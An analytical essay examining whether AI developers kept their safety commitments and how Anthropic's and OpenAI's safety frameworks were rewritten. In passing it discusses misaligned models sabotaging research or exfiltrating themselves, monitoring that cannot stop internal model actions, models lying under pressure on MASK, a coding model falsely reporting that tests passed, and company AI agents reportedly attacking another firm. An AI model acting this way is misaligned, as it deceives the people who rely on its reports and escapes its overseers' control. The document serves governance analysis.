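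In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have testers attack their models (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

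Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Red-teaming, for instance, became three indicators: whether a company tests its own models, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the dangers the commitment names. A company scored a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

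Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using the same criteria to judge whether a company had shown that it kept its word. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

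Companies scored highest on labelling, with an average of 92.2%, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and many got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of them got zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.

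Scores on individual indicators varied even more. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had the resources or authority to act. This pattern would fit companies keeping promises more readily when doing so also helps sales, though the study wasn't designed to test that.

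The scores may understate how well companies kept their promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence. A company may have good reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. Companies have less reason to keep quiet about rewards for outsiders who find flaws, where the average score was 34.4%, because these rewards attract reports only if people know about them.

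In other ways the scores are generous. Wang and colleagues accepted companies' own accounts as evidence, and gave credit for a helpful step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company could also score well for things it was doing before it signed, so the study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

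### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

On 5 July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. ("Compute" is computing power.)

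Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

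OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer, lawmakers asked the company what steps it was taking to provide the 20%, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman added in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

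The announcement's wording supports OpenAI more than its critics usually acknowledge. The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it never explicitly promised the computing power to one team. The 20% also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total later grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could meet the pledge late in the four years with a small share of its computing power.

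One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On that last reading, even the share The New Yorker reported would have fit the pledge.

But Altman's version is broader than the original. OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safe. If ordinary safety work counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit researchers, and its invitation to join came in the sentence after the pledge. Leike publicly stressed at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*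 (2023). Researchers who joined on that understanding had reason to feel misled when managers turned down their requests.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have resented losing a budget fight. But six people gave broadly the same account, and Leike supported part of it under his own name, so the shortage was almost certainly real. No one can say before July 2027 whether OpenAI broke the literal promise, and after that outsiders will be able to tell only if the company publishes how it used its computing power.

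### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The Midas Project, a campaign group, runs a website called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Everyone agrees that the rating required safeguards against misuse by customers, and OpenAI had them. The dispute is about misalignment, the danger that the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, so the main concern is how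 OpenAI uses the model internally, which press coverage of the release tended to obscure.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI concedes that its framework "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for internal use of any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but it could only review a model's actions afterward, not stop them. It acknowledged that this monitoring fell short of what an adequate report on internal safeguards would need.

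OpenAI said the requirement didn't apply. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged from indirect tests and the opinion of experts, including its own Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this autonomy. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the state law that now requires developers to follow their frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

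This is a reasonable account of the danger. A model that can find a security flaw but loses track of a long plan is unlikely to carry out a sabotage campaign. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test of the model's hacking skills, supports OpenAI's account. The model completed none of the multi-stage scenarios and often failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed the problem with its wording on the day of release.

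Critics deny that there was any ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the bloggers thezvi and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Some of the best evidence for their reading was written before the dispute, when there was no launch to defend or attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the April 2025 edition, said that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, though the "probably" gives OpenAI a little support.

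OpenAI also applied opposite standards of proof in the same report. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. On autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, yet it treated a lack of evidence as enough to waive the safeguards. The system card does contain evidence of autonomy, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI, saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Some of that persistence may have come from the centre's experts, who were using the model to look for bugs.

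The critics have the better case on the framework's wording, but OpenAI may well have been right about the danger. If OpenAI had noticed the ambiguity before release, it could have amended the framework first and explained why, so that outsiders could challenge the change before it affected a model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI has since gone further than it did with Codex. It says it monitors every use in which Astra, a more capable model, acts on its own, including in training, and that its security staff can interrupt risky activity.

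### Google's Deep Think update

Google's Frontier Safety Framework provides for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

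The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further evaluations, which showed the model was "safe to launch". Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that people had used the model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

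The inference is plausible but is based on timing. The jump in the puzzle score also exaggerates the change, because it compares a mode that uses extra reasoning with a model that doesn't. A fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. The passage Gallagher quotes calls for evaluation but doesn't mention publication, so if Google did run the additional tests before launch, it may have done everything it promised.

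The main reason for doubt is that Google first defended relying on the old evaluations and mentioned new ones only when pressed. Which model was underneath matters little, because the quoted rule depends on how much performance improved. Even allowing for the uneven comparison, a rise of more than 50 points looks material. Google could probably settle the question by publishing the additional evaluations with their dates. Until it does, the case against Google is weaker than the one against OpenAI, and the fullest account comes from the group making the accusation.

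### xAI's 50% limit

Under its August 2025 safety framework, xAI cannot deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of how often a model under pressure says things that contradict what it otherwise treats as true. According to Gallagher, xAI released a draft in February that was mostly placeholders, then published the framework six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments.

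One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a MASK score of 71.9%. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also concluded from company documents that the release violated the policy. Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

This argument has some merit. People mostly use a coding model to write and repair programs, so its answers to MASK's questions may reveal little about how it behaves in normal use, and a developer might sensibly set a different test for it. But Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of an AI is, if anything, greater when it acts on a user's behalf. A coding model that falsely reports that a program passed its tests can do real damage, because programmers rely on such reports and don't check every line.

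xAI's bigger difficulty is the order of events. It could have limited the rule to general-purpose chatbots when it wrote the framework, or named another test for coding models. Instead it relied on an exemption a week later, for a model that was almost 22 points over the limit.

This rule had the clear numerical threshold that graders ask for, and anyone could see that 71.9 is more than 50. But it did not constrain xAI, because xAI also decided which models the rule covered. A usable threshold has to specify its scope as precisely as its value, and someone other than the launch team has to decide on exceptions.

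xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this the model's honesty rate but also places it just below the threshold, so it is presumably the rate of dishonesty.) The limit may have pushed xAI to make the model more honest, which would be a success for the framework. xAI may also have trained the model to do well on MASK in particular, or the result may be chance. As with the pollution readings in Gujarat, it would take a separate test to find out.

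### Different failures, different remedies

The critics describe all these cases as broken promises, but they differ in how the promise failed and in what would resolve the dispute.

| Case | What went wrong, on the evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for superalignment | Vague wording: OpenAI never said how to count the 20% or when the team would get it | An account of the computing power used for superintelligence alignment up to July 2027 |
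| GPT-5.3-Codex | Exemption by interpretation: OpenAI read a condition into its own rule | A ruling by a court or regulator on what the framework required |
| Deep Think | Late disclosure at least, and a breach if Google ran no new evaluations before launch | Google's additional evaluations, with dates |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Plain breach, unless coding models were exempt from the start | The text of the framework as it stood on the day of release |

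Vague wording is the easiest of these problems to prevent, since a company can define its terms when it makes the promise, but the hardest to punish, because nobody can prove a breach. Requiring companies to publish safety results on or before the day of release would remove most of the doubt about whether a disclosure was late. A fine makes sense when a company plainly breaks a promise.

Cases where a company interprets a rule as not applying to its model are harder to deal with, because every rule needs interpreting and some exemptions will be correct. But the company decides on the exemption when it has a finished model to sell, and the laboratory experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that even its honest employees will tend to find the convenient reading more convincing. It would help if the company published its interpretation before the launch and let someone outside the company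 rule on it. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships.

The Midas Project also criticises Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment. That is a separate complaint, because openly amending a rule is different from breaking it, though the result for the public may be much the same.

### The promises nobody writes about

Gallagher concludes that companies seem to put a launch ahead of a safety commitment when the two conflict. The cases on Watchtower can't establish how often that happens, because a tracker of violations doesn't record the promises that companies kept. A list of five breaches, for example, could mean that companies broke half of ten promises or kept nearly all of 200.

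The Codex system card describes a promise that OpenAI kept. The company treated the model as High for biological and chemical dangers too, and applied the safeguards it uses for other models with that rating. This attracted little attention because there was nothing to dispute. A delay that prevents an accident is even harder to notice, especially if the company never announces it.

The Midas Project also has a stake in the results, because it campaigns for stricter rules and gains attention when it finds a violation. But it reports the companies' replies, which makes its claims easier to check.

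Outsiders also miss breaches that leave no public trace, and nobody knows whether these outnumber the kept promises they miss. Critics of OpenAI over Codex and xAI over Grok relied on documents the companies had published themselves, and a company that disclosed less would have been harder to catch. The public learned that the superalignment team had been refused computing power only because people close to the team talked to a reporter. Kahn says they feared losing their jobs or their shares for doing so.

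Wang and colleagues largely avoided the first problem by scoring every company on the same list of promises, but they had to rely on what the companies said about themselves. A better check would combine a fixed list with access to internal records. For example, before a developer's next ten releases, an auditor could list every test, safeguard and approval the framework requires, and afterwards count how many were carried out on time. This would give a compliance rate, which none of the existing evidence can provide.

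## How two safety frameworks were rewritten

A developer that openly amends a promise breaks no rule, so even an auditor with full access to its records would find nothing wrong. Readers have to compare the old text with the new to see what changed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023, and both companies have since changed what would make them stop. Anthropic's changes are better documented. The company had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and the person who led the largest rewrite has publicly explained why he wanted it.

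### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. If Anthropic could not put the required level in place, it would pause. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original text had only a narrow exception for rivals. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

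The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it widened the exception into a true competitor clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. In return, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

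The second version also loosened the rules on testing. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists some lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months, because rushing makes tests worse. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

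An outsider can check a date or a fixed test much more easily than the quality of an argument. Still, the longer interval may well have produced better tests, and few companies volunteer that they missed a deadline by three days.

Anthropic made two smaller amendments shortly before it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, on 22 May 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it changed a footnote about who the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

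Anthropic's reason for the footnote was that the main danger at that level came from many amateurs getting help with weapons, and amateurs were more likely to trick the model than to get a stolen copy from an employee. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier, when no finished model depended on the answer.

### The first real test

Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called the launch of Opus 4 the policy's "first real test". In internal trials, the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy required stricter safeguards if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below it.

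Anthropic applied them, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decided who deserved an exemption. Many of these people had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy.

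This is good evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does. But the rule Anthropic kept was one it could meet alone and "at reasonable costs", as it said of the ASL-3 safeguards when announcing version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). The safeguards for the next level would have been far more expensive.

### February 2026

Under the policy at the time, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main dangers from the model pursuing its own aims and explained how the company had reduced them.

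On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

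Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped both the threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case. Williams and Freund trace both changes. The only remaining threshold for AI research was much higher, set at the point where AI would compress two years of progress into one.

When Anthropic rewrote its framework, it had already published much of the analysis that crossing the old threshold would have required, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year. These facts weaken the suspicion, which the dates alone would raise, that Anthropic moved the threshold because its model was about to cross it. Karnofsky had also wanted the rewrite done faster, because he expected the old rules to become much more burdensome soon.

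### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It moves the most demanding safeguards to the second list. For example, Anthropic had planned to require itself to protect against theft by state-backed hackers, but now recommends this protection to the industry. It corresponds roughly to level 4 on the RAND scale that Google also uses.

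The competitor clause remained in a different form. The table compares the three main versions, and the latest wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it could not provide the safeguards required for a model | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | As before | A rival at or near the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
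| 3.4 (July 2026) | If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors can argue convincingly that their risks are contained | In the first case, losing its belief that it has a significant lead; in the second, matching those competitors' safeguards |

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

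This also changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure how close its rivals are. It usually will be, since they keep unreleased models secret, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. For example, it may not know whether its nearest competitor is three months or a year behind. Version 2.0 would have required it to wait for its safeguards unless it concluded that a careless rival was at or near the threshold. Version 3.4 requires it to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody is close, so the same uncertainty lets it go ahead.

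The duty to delay also covers fewer dangers than before. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Even if Anthropic were two years ahead of every other developer and had a model able to help a well-funded team create a new pathogen, these clauses would not require it to wait for the safeguards it recommends to the industry. Anthropic would still apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses don't cover.

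A model reaches the automation threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times as effective, because two years of progress (9 × 9) would happen in one.

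Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it specified that progress must speed up. If AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady, the model would not cross the threshold by this route. The change is logical because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the duty to delay, which is most of what remains of the old pause commitment, depends on it.

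### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had expected that when a model reached one of its thresholds, it could clearly show governments and rivals that a danger had arrived. In practice it entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

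The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but it says they turned to competitiveness and growth instead. Some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cites RAND's judgment that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

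These rest on an argument about rivals. Anthropic writes in the policy that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the pause because of a competitive disadvantage it expected but had not yet faced.

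Anthropic also rejected the easier option of keeping the old policy's structure and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. That would have attracted fewer headlines, and few outsiders would have noticed, because Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and says he is speaking for himself. His account is unusually useful because he describes from the inside how a rule with serious consequences affected the people applying it.

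People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft once models reached the higher thresholds, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either. Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over the threshold would have a consequence that the company's leaders considered disastrous. According to Karnofsky, this created pressure to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he says he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

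Karnofsky's admission that there was pressure deserves more weight than his view that it did no harm. He was in a position to see the pressure, and he had little to gain by admitting it except support for the change he wanted. People tend to underestimate this kind of influence, though, as Moore's advisers did. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his family has a large stake in the company.

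He argues that under the old policy, staff writing a risk assessment would constantly have had to show either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards met the standard. His remedy was to remove the requirement that the company stop if they couldn't, which makes it easier for them to answer honestly.

That is probably true, but it removes the consequence that made the answer matter. In Gujarat, honest readings led plants to clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. Anthropic could have relieved the same pressure by keeping the pause and letting people outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the line. It objects to this too, saying that no established organisations exist to review its risk assessments, and an outsider would face the same ambiguous test results. Still, either change would have made the assessment more honest, and Anthropic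 chose the one that left it free to continue.

Karnofsky thinks a strict promise is not always safer. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because a rule that burdens the company heavily and protects little may discredit safety work inside the company and discourage rivals from copying it. He also thinks a unilateral pause today would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has described some in a private document, but he says he can't define them well enough to commit the company to them.

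### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Version 3.0 added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report gives Anthropic's view of how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already assessed. Anthropic must also explain where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends to the industry.

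The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies heavily on the rival argument to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. In that case, Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. These requirements make the argument modestly harder to use. Google's framework, for example, has no equivalent.

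Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic says it is already running trial reviews and plans to make them routine. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to require a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

Under the July edition, Anthropic now has to disclose that it has made a redaction, but it no longer has to show the full report to all employees with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 of them. Anthropic says it needs to protect sensitive information as the company grows. The policy relies on employees who see the full report to object if too much is redacted from the public version, so fewer people can now perform that check.

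The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its own progress in public, but the goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal is to build a system that attacks Anthropic's safeguards and finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme do.

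Karnofsky hopes that the prospect of embarrassment will make the goals effective. Anthropic chose them after asking the staff who would do the work whether each was achievable. That should produce goals that people take seriously, though it also favours goals they expected to meet. By 2 April, five weeks after publication, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

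### Had anyone promised to pause?

Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but speak only for themselves. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the text.

They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the competitor clause, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the last. Using the clause would have required Anthropic to argue that its model added little danger, which would have tempted it to understate the danger. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that no other frontier developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They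 had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so the loss seems smaller to them than to people who had expected it to.

thezvi is harsher, though he too thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise. In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that being right to abandon a promise does not excuse a company from the consequences of having made it. He collects evidence that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding.

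Much of the evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees told him the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He says they also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Those conversations were private, but a public exchange supports his account. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

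Hubinger now says that he was describing what the text required and never claimed the text would stay the same. This is narrowly correct, since Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the policy. But the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop, and a reader of the reply would have concluded that it would. Karnofsky concedes part of this and regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

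Anthropic benefited from that impression. According to thezvi, people decided whether to support the company partly because of such assurances. He compares the episode to an earlier belief, also spread in conversations with staff, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The company says it never promised that, and it now builds some of the most capable models.

Anthropic has promised to publish Risk Reports on a schedule, maintain its ASL-3 protections, and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It could amend those rules too, but until it does, anyone can see whether a report is late. thezvi therefore goes too far when he writes, in a second post, that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

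### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI made most of its changes by redefining what its framework covers, which makes them harder to see. It has never announced that it was giving up its equivalent of the pause.

The first Preparedness Framework, published as a trial version in December 2023, rated each model low, medium, high or critical for four dangers: cyber attacks, persuasion, the model's own autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or lower.

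OpenAI's April 2025 edition kept only the two upper levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. This may change little in practice, because safeguards could also lower a model's score under the old rule. But the 2023 edition described what a medium risk looked like, while the 2025 edition leaves the company's decision-makers to judge which safeguards are sufficient.

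The list of dangers changed more. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to its usage rules, while Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also added AI self-improvement as a tracked danger and moved long-range autonomy to a group of topics for further research, which don't carry the same thresholds and required safeguards. Ten months later, OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by claiming that the model lacked autonomy. Nothing suggests that OpenAI moved the category with that case in mind, but the change meant that an important exemption depended on one of the abilities the company was least prepared to measure.

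The 2025 edition also introduced a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

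These conditions are stricter in some ways than Anthropic's present terms. OpenAI starts from its full requirements and can depart from them only after a rival's release, which outsiders can see. This is closer to Anthropic's second version than to its third. The weak point is the comparison with the rival. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The only real limit would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself.

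In both editions, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the leaders' decision. An adviser who thinks a model has reached Critical therefore needs to persuade the executives whose launch that finding would stop, or hope that the board overrules them.

In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules again, after its AI agents attacked another company that summer. Neither earlier revision followed a serious accident. An accident is a reason to make rules stricter, so the new version should show what OpenAI learned from this one. If OpenAI leaves the competitor clause and its leaders' power to overrule their advisers unchanged, it will have learned mainly about the technical cause.

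### Did they learn, or give in?

Companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened their promises. In the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, reviewers criticised four companies, including Google DeepMind, for weakening their commitments to pause. The companies may have done this because experience showed them that the early rules were badly designed, or because competition made the rules too expensive.

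The rewrites show real evidence of learning. The first frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and nobody could have discovered in 2023 the difficulty Anthropic has had with biological tests. Anthropic also made some rules stricter, giving the Trust more say over outside reviews and subjecting internal models to more scrutiny. It published its opinion of its own risks, which a company interested only in speed would not have needed to do.

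But Anthropic relaxed the rules that could delay a model, and most of what it tightened requires it to write, disclose or consult. The discovery about biology could also have led to the opposite conclusion, because a cautious company might set its thresholds lower or wait longer if tests can't show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic did reason that way in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model that might not have needed them. It reasoned differently about the higher levels, where caution could have meant years of delay.

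The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the change and presents the strength of that competition as something it learned. Economists would have predicted the result from the start, because keeping a commitment to pause takes far more sacrifice than making one. The public record can't show whether Anthropic's leaders would have found the policy's flaws so persuasive if keeping it had required no sacrifice.

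Internal documents might help to separate the explanations by showing whether staff raised the design flaws before the thresholds came close. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the policy's first real test. That slightly supports the view that the company was learning, though he already expected the later thresholds to be too burdensome to meet. A company that had yielded only to competition should restore its old rules if rivals became more careful or a law bound them all. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder than it has for regulation that would bind everyone.

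The most direct evidence would be a Risk Report in which Anthropic found a high risk that it could reduce only by waiting. Under the old policy, the company had said in advance what it would do in that case, but now it will decide at the time.

### The value of a promise that can change

Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. The rewrite took a year of effort, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Trust. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

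That is a fair way to judge a policy, but it overlooks that a promise lets other people plan before they know how things will turn out. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to pause, or a lawmaker who therefore saw less need for a strict law, can't undo that decision when the company publishes an honest explanation two years later. The year of internal work gave them no warning either, and Anthropic's own rules allow it to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

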